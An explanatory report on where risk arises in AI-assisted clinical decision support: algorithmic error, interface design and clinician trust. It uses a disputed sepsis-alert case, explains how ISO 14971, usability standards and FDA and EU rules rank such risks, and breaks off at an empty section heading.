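# Sources of risk in AI-assisted clinical decision support: interface design, trust and algorithmic error

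## What AI decision support does and where it can go wrong

Clinical decision support software gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient, but the clinician still makes the decision. Older programs apply hand-written rules, such as a warning when two prescriptions clash. AI versions use statistical models that learn from past records, scans or text, and hospitals use them to read images, warn that a patient is getting worse and suggest treatment. Patients can be harmed because the advice is wrong, the display is misleading, or the clinician trusts the software too much or too little. Safety engineers have to decide which of these problems to address first, and a single case rarely provides enough evidence to decide.

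### The sepsis alert in Henderson

In *AI enters the exam room*, published in Scientific American in February 2026, the journalist Hilke Schellmann described a dispute over an automated alert at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. While he listened to the ambulance report, the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. The charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Because her kidneys were not working properly, he warned that the usual large volume of fluid could overload her body and collect in her lungs. The charge nurse pointed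 to the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The ending is different in an earlier Associated Press story, which Euronews published as *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025). There, the physician's intervention led to a slow infusion of fluids. The story does not mention dopamine, and it attributes the flag to the hospital's "computer system". Both accounts seem to rely on Hart's own description. A hospital spokesperson declined to discuss the case with Scientific American.

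Neither account reveals whether the woman had sepsis, so it is unclear whether the model was at fault. If she had sepsis, the flag was correct, and the fluid, which came from the protocol, was the unsuitable part. The alert's design is just as hard to judge, because nobody has described whether the screen gave reasons or showed that she was on dialysis. The pressure to comply is the best documented of the three possible problems, because a senior colleague cited the alert in response to an objection at the bedside. Even so, the charge nurse may have believed the alert or only felt bound by the protocol, and those would call for different remedies.

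The tool may not have been AI in the current sense. Dignity Health, which runs the hospital, had added the St. John Sepsis Agent to its electronic records by 2016, according to SAS's *Dignity Health demonstrates the power of advanced analytics at HIMSS16* (2016). That product searches the record for a standard set of signs of inflammation. No evidence confirms or rules out that it was the tool used on Hart's patient.

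*Incident 1374* (2026), the case's entry in the AI Incident Database, relies on the one magazine article. It lists the developer and product as unknown and uses the article's publication date because the real date is missing. An automatic classifier nonetheless filed the event under "Lack of capability or robustness", with AI as the main cause. Anyone who counts such labels will count Henderson as a failure of the model, although the underlying account does not support that.

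The 2021 international sepsis guidelines recommend 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight within three hours, or 2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram patient. According to the background to *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease*, patients with advanced kidney disease are prone to fluid overload, so Hart's worry about the fluid had a sound physiological basis. The outcome data are less clear. *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation* reports that the guidelines give no separate advice for kidney failure, and that many studies have found no significant difference in complications between these patients and others after the standard dose.

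Those findings may overstate the safety of the standard dose, because doctors may already have been giving less fluid to the patients who looked most fragile. No prospective study has looked specifically at fluid resuscitation in long-term dialysis patients, according to *Care of the chronic dialysis patient in the intensive care unit*, and such patients consistently receive less fluid than comparable people with sepsis. Hart may have prevented a serious complication, or he may have resisted a treatment that would have done the woman no harm. We can't tell which from the published research.

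### What the tools do

Image reading dominates the research. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*. Of these, 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation, much of it on X-rays and scans. Typically the model marks a suspected fracture or nodule and the clinician decides whether it is real. Only 20 studies dealt with screening and triage and 26 with treatment decisions. Four of those 26 evaluated the tool by patient outcomes.

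Early-warning tools analyze patient records rather than images. They recalculate a patient's risk as new measurements arrive and send an alert when the risk passes a set level. In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared one developed at Johns Hopkins University, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) relays claims from the university's own press release that the system finds sepsis two to 48 hours earlier than traditional methods and has cut deaths by nearly 20%.

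Treatment tools recommend an action, such as a drug dose. In the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta describes UpDoc, which the same agency cleared in 2025. It gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes, within targets and limits that a clinician sets. Because the instructions go to the patient, UpDoc is at best a borderline case of decision support.

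Clinicians also consult large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, by typing a question about a patient. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR lets them query the medical record directly. TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical* describes a 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1 models, which date from 2024, outperformed physicians on six reasoning tasks. However, better answers do not guarantee that patients will do better, and Gupta cites a 2026 Kenyan trial in which AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure.

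These categories describe a tool's purpose but not how much it may do by itself. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, Journal of Medical Internet Research, November 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy. The examples below apply its definitions to the kinds of tools described above.

| Level | Name | What the software may do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Supply information | Searching a patient's record |
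| A1 | Advisory decision support | Warn or recommend | A sepsis flag |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action, which goes ahead only once a clinician approves it for that patient | A drafted order awaiting a signature |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Act within limits, without approval case by case | Insulin instructions within a clinician's limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage care over time and adapt as it goes | A hypothetical system that runs and revises a long-term treatment plan |

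The boundaries between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3 matter most. At A2, the software starts to prepare actions that are ready to carry out, and a clinician must give informed approval for the particular case before anything happens. At A3, that approval is no longer required. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* treats an order set that a doctor must sign and an order that the software places itself as different levels of agency, even though they may look identical in the record. It recommends human oversight before any irreversible step instead of a nominal review at the end.

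A level belongs to one task and one action in one workflow, so a single product can have several. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises an evaluation of an alert that calls a hospital's rapid response team automatically. Nobody approves the call, which seems to make it A3. For the treatment that follows, the same alert is only a warning, or A1. (Inpatient deaths were lower with the automatic calls, though an association of this kind can have other explanations.)

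The Henderson alert was also A1 on paper, because no fluid would flow until a nurse started it. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* points out that nominally optional advice can still have real influence when staff routinely defer to it or the institution makes it hard to deviate. Liu and Liu include this kind of influence in their description of the setup, but they base the level on who authorises and carries out the action. The alert would therefore stay at A1 however strongly the protocol encouraged staff to follow it. Another scheme, in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, sorts tasks by clinical risk, how easily someone can verify the output and how urgent the decision is, and it reserves high-stakes, time-critical judgements for physicians. Starting fluids in an emergency would probably fall into that reserved tier, so the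 same alert looks more worrying under this scheme, which classifies the task rather than who authorises and performs it. Liu and Liu also say that their levels still need independent testing, including whether different people would assign the same tool to the same level.

### From patient data to treatment

A sepsis alert starts with data from the patient's record, which is always incomplete. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models lack much of what clinicians notice, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Hart could see the catheter, but it is also unknown whether the record contained it when the woman arrived.

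Sometimes a tool's sensors don't measure the signs of the condition it is meant to detect. UC Davis Health piloted the BioButton, a patch that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, on a bone marrow transplant unit. Nurses there heard that it could help catch bleeding strokes early. One of them, Melissa Beebe, objected that the early signs are slurred speech, poor balance or trouble rousing the patient, none of which the device measures.

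The model then turns the data into a score or a recommendation. An algorithmic error is a wrong or unsuitable output at this point, whatever the cause. Causes include bad data, a hospital whose patients differ from the ones the model learned from, and a badly chosen alarm level. Epic, a large supplier of medical record software, sold a sepsis model that later evaluations found substantially less accurate than its marketing claimed. Epic says that clinical studies found better outcomes with the model and that a second version performs better. Whether an output is unsuitable can depend on what counts as the output. If Hart's patient did have sepsis, the flag itself was correct, but an analyst who counts the fluid protocol as part of the output would find a serious error.

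Some tools display their output only after the clinician has made a first assessment, and others show it from the start. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) calls these arrangements sequential and concurrent, respectively. The Henderson flag was concurrent, appearing even before Hart had examined anyone. An interface problem is a display, alert or control that leads the user to miss, misread or misapply the output. For example, according to Beebe, the BioButton's alerts flagged changes in vital signs without specifics, so a nurse could not tell what to look for. UC Davis dropped the device after about a year and said its alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors.

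Clinicians can misjudge automated advice in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow it without enough checking, including when it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is right. The charge nurse's insistence looks like automation bias, though obeying a protocol would look the same to an observer. Amol Verma, a physician, described the opposite habit on an episode of CMAJ Podcasts, saying that hospital staff who work with sepsis or deterioration alerts get used to tuning them out. Beebe similarly complained in IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* that the number of false alarms makes it hard to know when an alert is accurate.

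The last step is treatment, which usually involves several clinicians. In Henderson, the charge nurse acted on the flag, Hart examined the patient, and the physician came in only because the disagreement was loud enough to overhear.

A problem at one step often shows up at another. If a model raises too many false alarms, nurses learn to ignore them, and one of them may then ignore a true one. An investigator who starts from events at the bedside will record a human failure, but the same investigator starting from the alarm log could blame the model or whoever set the alarm threshold. It is therefore risky to sort cases into algorithmic error, interface problems and misplaced trust and count each separately.

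### Hazard, harm, trust and reliance

Harm is injury or damage to a patient's health. A hazard is a condition or system state that can lead to harm, and risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. In Henderson, the hazard was a standing instruction to give a large volume of fluid to someone who might not be able to get rid of it. The feared harm was fluid in the lungs, though neither account reports that this happened. The risk is unknown because nobody has good figures for the likelihood of that harm.

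Trust and reliance are easy to confuse. Trust is an attitude: Strong and colleagues define it as a willingness to accept vulnerability under uncertainty, based on what one expects of the system. Reliance is a behaviour, namely acting on the output. The two can come apart. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that his colleagues have trouble trusting alerts from a central monitoring team, and he puts the false ones at roughly half. Hospital policy still obliges bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. They respond to alerts they don't trust. (Kaiser says that it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions with the care team.)

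Strong and colleagues found that 57 of their 140 studies measured trust explicitly, and 41 of those relied on self-report, mostly questionnaire items about confidence or willingness to use a tool. A clinician's questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how they respond to a wrong recommendation. The usual goal is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the tool is for the case at hand. To check for it, researchers need to know both what the clinician did and whether the advice was right.

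### An invented calculation

Some arithmetic shows why it is hard to say which source of risk is bigger. All the numbers here are invented. A tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10% are wrong, and clinicians accept 40% of the wrong ones:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 40 wrong decisions

Halving either the error rate to 5% or the acceptance rate to 20% reduces the result to 20, so the product alone does not show whether the model or the clinician matters more.

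Lowering the error rate by one percentage point, from 10% to 9%, prevents four wrong decisions, while lowering the acceptance rate by one point, from 40% to 39%, prevents one. An analyst who compares percentage points will therefore rank improving the model first, while one who compares proportional changes will rank the two improvements equally. The formula also omits the cost of each improvement, which a hospital would want to know.

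The multiplication also assumes that one rate stays still while the other moves. Suppose the error rate falls to 5%, and clinicians who now see fewer mistakes check less and accept 70% of the wrong advice that remains:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 35 wrong decisions

The better model prevented five wrong decisions instead of 20. If acceptance had risen to 80%, it would have prevented none. Researchers can test how far people behave like this by planting wrong advice and measuring how often clinicians follow it.

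Rejecting good advice has a price too. In the original example 900 recommendations are correct. If clinicians reject 30% of them, and a tenth of the rejected ones would have corrected a mistake, then

900 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 27 corrections lost

An improvement therefore has to reduce the total of wrong decisions and lost corrections. If training made clinicians warier of all advice, they might accept only 20% of wrong advice but reject 60% of right advice. Wrong decisions would then fall from 40 to 20, but lost corrections would rise from 27 to 54, and the total would rise from 67 to 74. The less careful clinicians with the better model may have a lower total. If their greater trust also cuts their rejection of right advice to 15%, they lose about 14 corrections, for a total of about 49. Some apparent complacency could be a reasonable response to a tool that has improved.

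Adding up these totals treats every decision as equally serious, so a missed case of sepsis counts the same as an unnecessary blood test. It also assumes the clinician would have got the case right without the bad advice, which won't always be true. To estimate risk from these counts, an analyst has to decide how severe each outcome is and how to weigh severity against likelihood, and safety standards have formal rules for that.

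## How safety standards justify putting one risk before another

ISO 14971 is the international standard that medical device manufacturers use to manage risk. A manufacturer that follows it identifies hazards, estimates the risk from each, reduces the risks it finds unacceptable and keeps collecting evidence once the product is on sale. The standard does not rank risks. Each company defines acceptable risk for itself, and the order in which it places risks depends on that definition and on how it describes each problem.

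### From hazard to residual risk

The current edition of ISO 14971 dates from December 2019. *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022) explains it step by step. Van Vroonhoven writes as an insider. He works on standards at Philips and is convener of the ISO working group behind the newer guidance on machine learning, according to *Data Bias in AI/ML-Enabled MedTech Takes Center Stage* (Schmitt, 2024).

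Suppose a tool recommends how much fluid to give patients with suspected sepsis. The manufacturer first writes down the intended use, including which patients and users the tool is for, where it will be used and how it reaches its result. It must also consider misuse it can reasonably foresee from ordinary human behaviour. It then looks for hazards, such as a recommended volume that is too large for someone on dialysis.

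That hazard hurts nobody until a sequence of events exposes a patient to it. For example, the record might not mention that a patient is on dialysis, so the model calculates the standard fluid volume. The screen shows that volume without a caveat, and a nurse starts the infusion. The patient is now receiving more fluid than her body can clear, which is the hazardous situation, and the harm would be fluid in her lungs.

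The manufacturer estimates how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, then compares the result with its acceptability criteria. If the risk is unacceptable, the manufacturer must add a risk control, verify that it works and estimate the risk that remains, called the residual risk. If the residual risk is still unacceptable and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may argue that the device's benefits outweigh it. If that argument fails, the manufacturer must change the device, narrow its intended use (by excluding dialysis patients, for example) or abandon it.

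Senior management sets the policy behind the criteria for acceptable risk, taking account of regulations, other standards, the state of the art and stakeholders' known concerns. The criteria go into a plan at the start, which makes it harder to adjust them later to suit the risk estimates. Even so, two companies with identical estimates could treat different risks first.

The way analysts divide up a problem also affects which risks come first. One hazard can lead to several hazardous situations, and one situation can lead to harms of different severity. Van Vroonhoven wants each assessed separately, including the milder ones, because a mild harm that happens often can be a bigger risk than a severe one that is very rare. But a team can make a large problem look small by splitting it into many entries. If the analysts enter "the model is wrong" once and list twelve ways to misread the screen,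 each of the twelve may be judged acceptable on its own. The standard addresses this in a later step, where the manufacturer weighs all the residual risks together against the benefits of the device.

### Where the clinician's decision goes in the estimate

Analysts can split the probability of harm into two factors:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. In decision support, a wrong recommendation usually affects the patient only if a clinician accepts it. Analysts can include the probability of that acceptance in either P1 or P2, depending on how they define the hazardous situation.

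Take the invented rates from the earlier calculation, in which 10% of recommendations are wrong and clinicians accept 40% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that 5% of patients treated on wrong advice come to harm. If the hazardous situation is treatment based on wrong advice, acceptance belongs in P1:

P1 = 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04

P2 = 0.05

P = 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002

If the hazardous situation is wrong advice on the screen, acceptance moves to P2:

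P1 = 0.10

P2 = 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02

P = 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002

Both versions give two harmed patients per 1,000 recommendations. Putting acceptance in P1 fits the standard's definitions better, since a hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to a hazard, and advice that nobody has acted on exposes no one. But if the model raises no alert for a patient with sepsis, she is already going without treatment, and whether she is harmed depends on whether a clinician notices unprompted.

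Whether acceptance is counted in P1 or P2 doesn't change their product, but it can change who supplies the numbers. Developers can measure the model's error rate on test data, while P2, the probability that a hazardous situation injures someone, is more a question for doctors. If acceptance is part of P2, a doctor who is thinking about physiology may leave it out. This has the same effect as assuming that clinicians accept every wrong recommendation, and it raises the estimate from two harmed patients per 1,000 to five. A doctor who assumes that colleagues would notice the mistake will push the estimate towards zero. In both cases, a guess about behaviour is recorded in the file as a medical judgement.

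Analysts also need the acceptance rate for wrong advice, rather than the average for all advice, because clinicians may reject an absurd recommendation and accept a plausible one. This rate can vary for the same clinician. A nurse, for example, might accept more wrong advice when the screen hides missing data. The 40% rate therefore combines the effects of the display and of trust, and multiplying it by other figures won't separate them.

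Van Vroonhoven calls the split between P1 and P2 helpful but not mandatory. In Bills and O'Leary's forum exchange *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), O'Leary argues that nobody should use it, because it is a teaching aid and appears only in an informative annex, which creates no requirements. He has a point about practice, since few teams will have good figures for either factor. For decision support, though, the exercise at least makes the team write down where the clinician is involved.

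### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

Many manufacturers rate each risk with a matrix instead of multiplying probabilities. The matrix has bands of probability on one side and bands of severity on the other, and the cell where a risk's two bands meet gives its rating. In the invented matrix below, severity is the number of extra days a patient spends in hospital. This is cruder than the categories a manufacturer would use, but it makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

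| Probability of harm | Minor (under 2 days) | Serious (2 to 20 days) | Critical (over 20 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (over 10 per 1,000 uses) | Investigate | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Medium (1 to 10 per 1,000 uses) | Acceptable | Investigate | Unacceptable |
| Low (under 1 per 1,000 uses) | Acceptable | Acceptable | Investigate |

Suppose a confusing display harms 11 patients per 1,000 uses and keeps each of them in hospital for three extra days. That puts it in the high band for frequency and the serious band for severity, so it is rated "unacceptable". A model error harms nine patients per 1,000 uses and keeps each of them in hospital for 19 extra days. It falls in the medium and serious bands, so it is rated "investigate". The display problem therefore takes priority, even though the model error causes about five times as many extra hospital days per 1,000 uses (171 compared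 with 33).

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed the mathematics of these tables and found that such reversals, in which a smaller risk gets the higher rating, are a general weakness. A matrix can also give the same rating to very different risks. In the example, the medium and serious cell covers risks from 2 to 200 hospital days per 1,000 uses. Cox calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

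Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than ranking risks at random when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe. AI decision support may well have that pattern, with many small irritations from alerts and a few disastrous missed diagnoses. Cox also objected that the inputs need subjective judgement, so two users can give opposite ratings to the same risks, and that an organisation can't use the categories to decide how to divide its money among countermeasures.

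A risk matrix may sort real hazards well enough when their risks differ by a factor of a thousand. It is less reliable when the risks are close, as they could easily be in a choice between fixing a display and fixing a model. The risk priority number, which multiplies in a third score for how hard a failure is to detect, has related problems. Van Vroonhoven also warns that a risk chart alone does not provide criteria for acceptability, which must also draw on regulations and technical standards.

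### Why usability engineers put severity first

Usability engineers study how people operate a device and where they go wrong. Their main standard for medical devices is IEC 62366-1, and manufacturers feed the results of applying it back into the ISO 14971 process. IEC 62366-1 defines a use error as something a user does or fails to do that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected.

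The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the usual definition of risk, but in practice it considers severity the more meaningful guide to which use errors a manufacturer should design out or reduce. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), still listed as final guidance in April 2026, the FDA explains that the probability of a use error is very hard to determine and that many use errors are discovered only by watching people use the device. It asks manufacturers to concentrate on critical tasks, where a mistake or omission could cause serious harm, including compromised medical care.

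IEC/TR 62366-2, the companion report to the usability standard, gives similar advice. One clause covers choosing the final test's use scenarios by severity, though the next covers choosing them for other reasons.

A final usability test is small. FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users, and its aim is to find out why errors happen, not how often. Zampa, in *Making Way for Probability in Human Factors (Part I)*, objects that probability still decides which errors anyone sees. If an error affects a proportion p of users, the chance that it appears at least once among 15 participants is

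1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

FDA based its minimum partly on an experiment in which groups of 15 found, on average, 97% of the problems in a piece of software. Zampa points out that this result implies the problems were common, each affecting roughly 21% of users. By the same calculation, a group of 15 has a 14% chance of encountering an error that affects 1% of users, and a 1.5% chance of encountering one that affects 0.1%. A small test is therefore most likely to miss the rare, severe errors that a severity-first policy is meant to catch.

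Over-reliance on AI advice might be common enough to show up in testing. If clinicians accept 40% of wrong recommendations and each of 15 participants receives one, about six will accept it. But the test team has to plant the wrong recommendation, because if every scenario contains correct advice, participants can follow it without a visible error and the team won't learn whether they check it.

Severity-first selection can also put an interface problem ahead of a model error. Suppose tests show that the model misses sepsis in eight of every 1,000 patients, and that one in 20 of those misses leads to more than 20 extra days in hospital. The probability of that harm is 0.4 per 1,000, which falls in the matrix's low band and gives a rating of "investigate". Suppose also that the screen briefly shows the previous patient's score after a nurse opens a new record. The possible harm is the same,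 but nobody knows how often it happens. Following the usability guidance, the team treats reading the score as a critical task and tries to design the fault out, however rare it is. Even if the true rate of harm were 0.01 per 1,000, one-fortieth of the rate from the model error, the screen problem would still get attention first.

The manufacturer discounts the model's risk because its rate has been measured, but it can't do the same for the risk of a stale score, whose rate hasn't been. There is a reasonable case for putting the stale score first, since its rate might turn out to be high and it is probably cheap to fix. Ranking risks by severity is a sensible way to decide what to test, but that ranking isn't evidence that interfaces cause more harm than models. It also conflicts somewhat with van Vroonhoven's advice against looking only at worst cases.

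The reversal is not automatic. Zampa notes that even defenders of severity-first testing accept probability estimates at the end, when the manufacturer judges the residual risk. The difficulty of estimating probability also extends beyond use errors. ISO's general guidance on ISO 14971, *Medical devices* (2020), covers any risk whose probability analysts cannot estimate. STPA, a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback, does not use probabilities.

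### How the label chooses the remedy

ISO 14971 ranks the ways a manufacturer can deal with an unacceptable risk. The best option is a design that makes the hazardous situation impossible, such as electrical equipment with no live parts within reach. If the manufacturer can't do that, it should add protective measures, such as barriers or alarms. The last option is information for safety, which includes warnings, instructions and user training.

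The wording of a problem can determine where on this list a team starts looking. The three descriptions below all cover the same event from the earlier fluid example, and each suggests a remedy.

| Description of the problem | Likely remedy | Type of control |
|---|---|---|
| The model calculates a volume without knowing whether the patient is on dialysis | Give no volume until the user has confirmed the patient's dialysis status | Safe design |
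| The screen does not show that dialysis data are missing | Show an alarm beside the volume when the data are missing | Protective measure |
| The nurse trusts the recommendation too much | Train nurses to question the volume | Information and training |

A team that writes "clinician trust" in the first column is steering itself toward the weakest kind of control, because the label places the fault in the nurse's attitude, which a manufacturer can do little to change except by giving her information. The labels "interface" and "model" direct the team to parts of the product that engineers can alter.

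Sridhar, in *The Human Side of AI Medical Devices*, goes further and treats both over-reliance and under-reliance as failures in how a system communicates with its users. If the screen hides the model's uncertainty, clinicians may trust the model too readily. If an alert doesn't show which measurements triggered it, they may start to dismiss it. Sridhar is an engineer at the device maker Medtronic and offers no data, so this is an informed opinion. Accepting it would move most, but not all, trust problems up the order of controls. In Henderson, the protocol and a senior colleague's instruction, which screen designers don't control, also pushed Hart towards giving the fluid.

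The order of preference is also only a starting point. Manufacturers must verify that each control works, because a redesigned display reduces the risk no more than a leaflet would if clinicians don't read it. ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to check whether a design change creates new risks. For example, a tool that gives no fluid volume until someone confirms a patient's dialysis status could delay treatment for a patient who needs fluid quickly.

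IEC 62366-1 separates use errors from abnormal use, which it defines as deliberate acts that violate normal use and are beyond what the manufacturer can reasonably control through the interface. One of its examples is intentional disregard of information for safety. If the instructions warn clinicians never to rely on the tool alone and a busy doctor does so anyway, a manufacturer might try to classify this as abnormal use. The warning would then have helped to remove the problem from the interface team's responsibilities. That classification seems weak for automation bias, because most people who check too little have not decided to ignore a warning. Even if it were right, the manufacturer would still have to consider controls outside the interface.

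Accepting wrong advice from a model is hard to classify as use error. The usability standard excludes unexpected results caused by a malfunction from use error, and FDA excludes errors caused solely by device failure. A model that misses 5% of cases, the rate given in its specification, has arguably not malfunctioned, but a clinician who follows its wrong advice may have used the screen exactly as the designers expected. Two teams could therefore defend different classifications of the same event, one as a model limitation and the other as a use error.

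### When the clinician's check is the safeguard

Manufacturers of decision support tools can address the risk of a wrong output by relying on a clinician to review it. If they list that review as a risk control in the risk management file, over-reliance becomes a failure of that control, and it is as severe as whatever error gets through. Over-reliance on a tool that drafts appointment letters may do little harm, whereas over-reliance on one that doses insulin could kill someone. Analysts who rank risks by severity will therefore place over-reliance on a high-stakes tool near the top, even if nobody has measured how common it is.

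A risk's rating can depend heavily on how many wrong recommendations clinicians are assumed to catch. Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong and the manufacturer claims that clinicians catch 95% of them. Five patients per 1,000 then receive wrong treatment. If 5% of those patients come to harm, the probability of harm is 0.25 per 1,000, which is in the low band of the matrix, and a critical harm is rated "investigate". If clinicians in fact catch only 60%, then with the same model accuracy 40 patients per 1,000 receive wrong treatment, two come to harm, and the rating becomes "unacceptable".

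ISO 14971 provides a remedy in principle. It requires manufacturers to verify that their risk controls are effective, and this should include the clinician's check of the software's advice. To verify that check, a manufacturer would need to give representative users wrong advice and count how often they catch it. A sentence in the manual telling doctors to use their judgement is only "information for safety", the standard's least preferred kind of control. Software that makes doctors record their own assessment before it reveals its output could more plausibly count as a protective measure, provided that testing shows it helps.

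Van Vroonhoven, who does not discuss AI, advises against estimating the theoretical risk without a control that is always part of the design. That makes sense for an insulating cover, but if a manufacturer treats the clinician the same way, the risk file will never include how dangerous the model would be without a careful reader. He also warns that one control covering two independent risks may be unacceptable when the manufacturer evaluates the overall residual risk. In a decision-support file, the same doctor could be the control for dozens of risks, and fatigue on a night shift would weaken all of those controls at once.

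Analysts can also double-count harm. "The model misses sepsis" and "the clinician relies on the lack of an alert" may be two steps leading to the same injury, so entering the full harm in both rows and adding them up would count that injury twice. Ranking the rows against each other would mean comparing a fault with the failure to catch it.

### What current rules expect of the clinician

FDA uses automation bias mainly to decide which software it regulates. Its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains when software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. FDA replaced the 2022 version on January 6, 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes, and replaced that revision on January 29.

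Software must meet four criteria set by Congress to be exempt from regulation. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the developer does not intend the recommendation to be the main basis for the decision. To help with that review, FDA recommends providing a plain-language account of the data and methods behind the tool, and relevant facts about the individual patient, such as missing inputs.

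FDA's definition of automation bias includes failing to act because no prompt appeared. FDA expects the bias to increase in emergencies, when users lack time to consider other information. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision therefore fails the fourth criterion for exclusion from device regulation and remains a device. A tool that predicts the long-term risk of heart disease could avoid oversight, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours could not. By the same reasoning, an emergency sepsis alert would probably count as a device.

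JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the revision removed automation bias and time pressure from the test for whether software supports a professional's decision, and concludes that more software can now escape regulation. That may be right about the overall effect, but the January 29 text keeps both considerations under the fourth criterion. The larger gap is that clinicians may be able to check a recommendation without doing so. A developer can satisfy the criterion by supplying the right information, and FDA adds only that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether that information works. The safety of exempt software therefore depends mostly on the clinician's review, which FDA does not examine as it would a device.

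Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. Awareness alone counts as information and training, but the article also lets providers build oversight measures into the product. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since July 27 moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

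In England, manufacturers of health IT follow one clinical safety standard, DCB0129, and the organisations that deploy it follow another, DCB0160. Both require a hazard log, a written safety case and a clinician responsible for safety. The division suits decision support because a hospital controls things that a manufacturer can't, such as staffing or a protocol requiring nurses to start fluids after every alert. Two organisations can therefore have good reasons to rank the same tool's risks differently.

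In June, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, the first international guidance for manufacturers on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It adds no requirements to the main standard. In the final draft, which went to a vote in February, ISO described human oversight as critical for AI devices that operate with little or no direct user action. In the same draft, ISO asked that the risk team include someone trained in usability engineering, partly because users may interpret the output with their own bias.

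NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) reviews the guidance broadly favourably. It particularly praises a 15-row table of hazards that lists overtrust alongside poor data, overfitting and bias. This listing treats overtrust as a separate source of harm, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a failure to catch the other hazards. NSF's main criticism is that the guidance identifies hazards but rarely explains how much concern they warrant or how to measure them. A company can therefore follow the guidance and still have no figure for overtrust to compare with its model's error rate.

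The guidance excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF considers this boundary unclear, because these are also machine-learning models and a manufacturer might use a language model only to sort cases into fixed categories. ISO 14971 still covers such devices, but manufacturers will have to work out the risks specific to language models without this guidance.

### What outsiders can see of a ranking

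A manufacturer's risk file is normally private, so researchers have to rely on what regulators publish. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the public decision summaries for 691 AI devices that FDA cleared between 1995 and July 2023. Only 42 summaries, or 6.1%, reported any potential risk to health. Thirty summaries mentioned user errors, 29 algorithm errors and 17 physical harm, with some listing more than one.

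The near tie between user and algorithm errors is almost no help in judging which is the bigger risk, because the mention of a danger in a summary doesn't show how likely it is or where the manufacturer ranked it. The categories are also loose. Lin and colleagues give "misinterpretation of results" as an example of a user error, although a confusing display could be the cause. Their sample also extends well beyond decision support and includes whole imaging machines.

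The summaries for 496 devices (71.8%) contained no safety assessment results. The manufacturers may still have done the assessments, because a public summary can leave out much of what is in a company's file. Results were missing for 486 of the 668 devices that FDA cleared as substantially equivalent to an existing product, compared with nine of the 20 that went through its review for new types of device. The share of devices with reported results also fell, from 36.8% of those cleared before 2021 to 13.4% of those cleared from 2021 onwards.

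## Hazard analyses that model the clinician and the AI as one control system

Manufacturers' risk files are mostly private, but academic teams publish hazard analyses that show how they got from a list of dangers to a list of priorities. Some use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson of MIT developed in the late 2000s, according to *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*. STPA treats people and machines as controllers, which give commands and receive feedback. A thermostat is a controller because it switches on the heating and then measures the room's temperature. So is a nurse who starts an infusion and watches the patient's blood pressure.

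### Accidents in which no part fails

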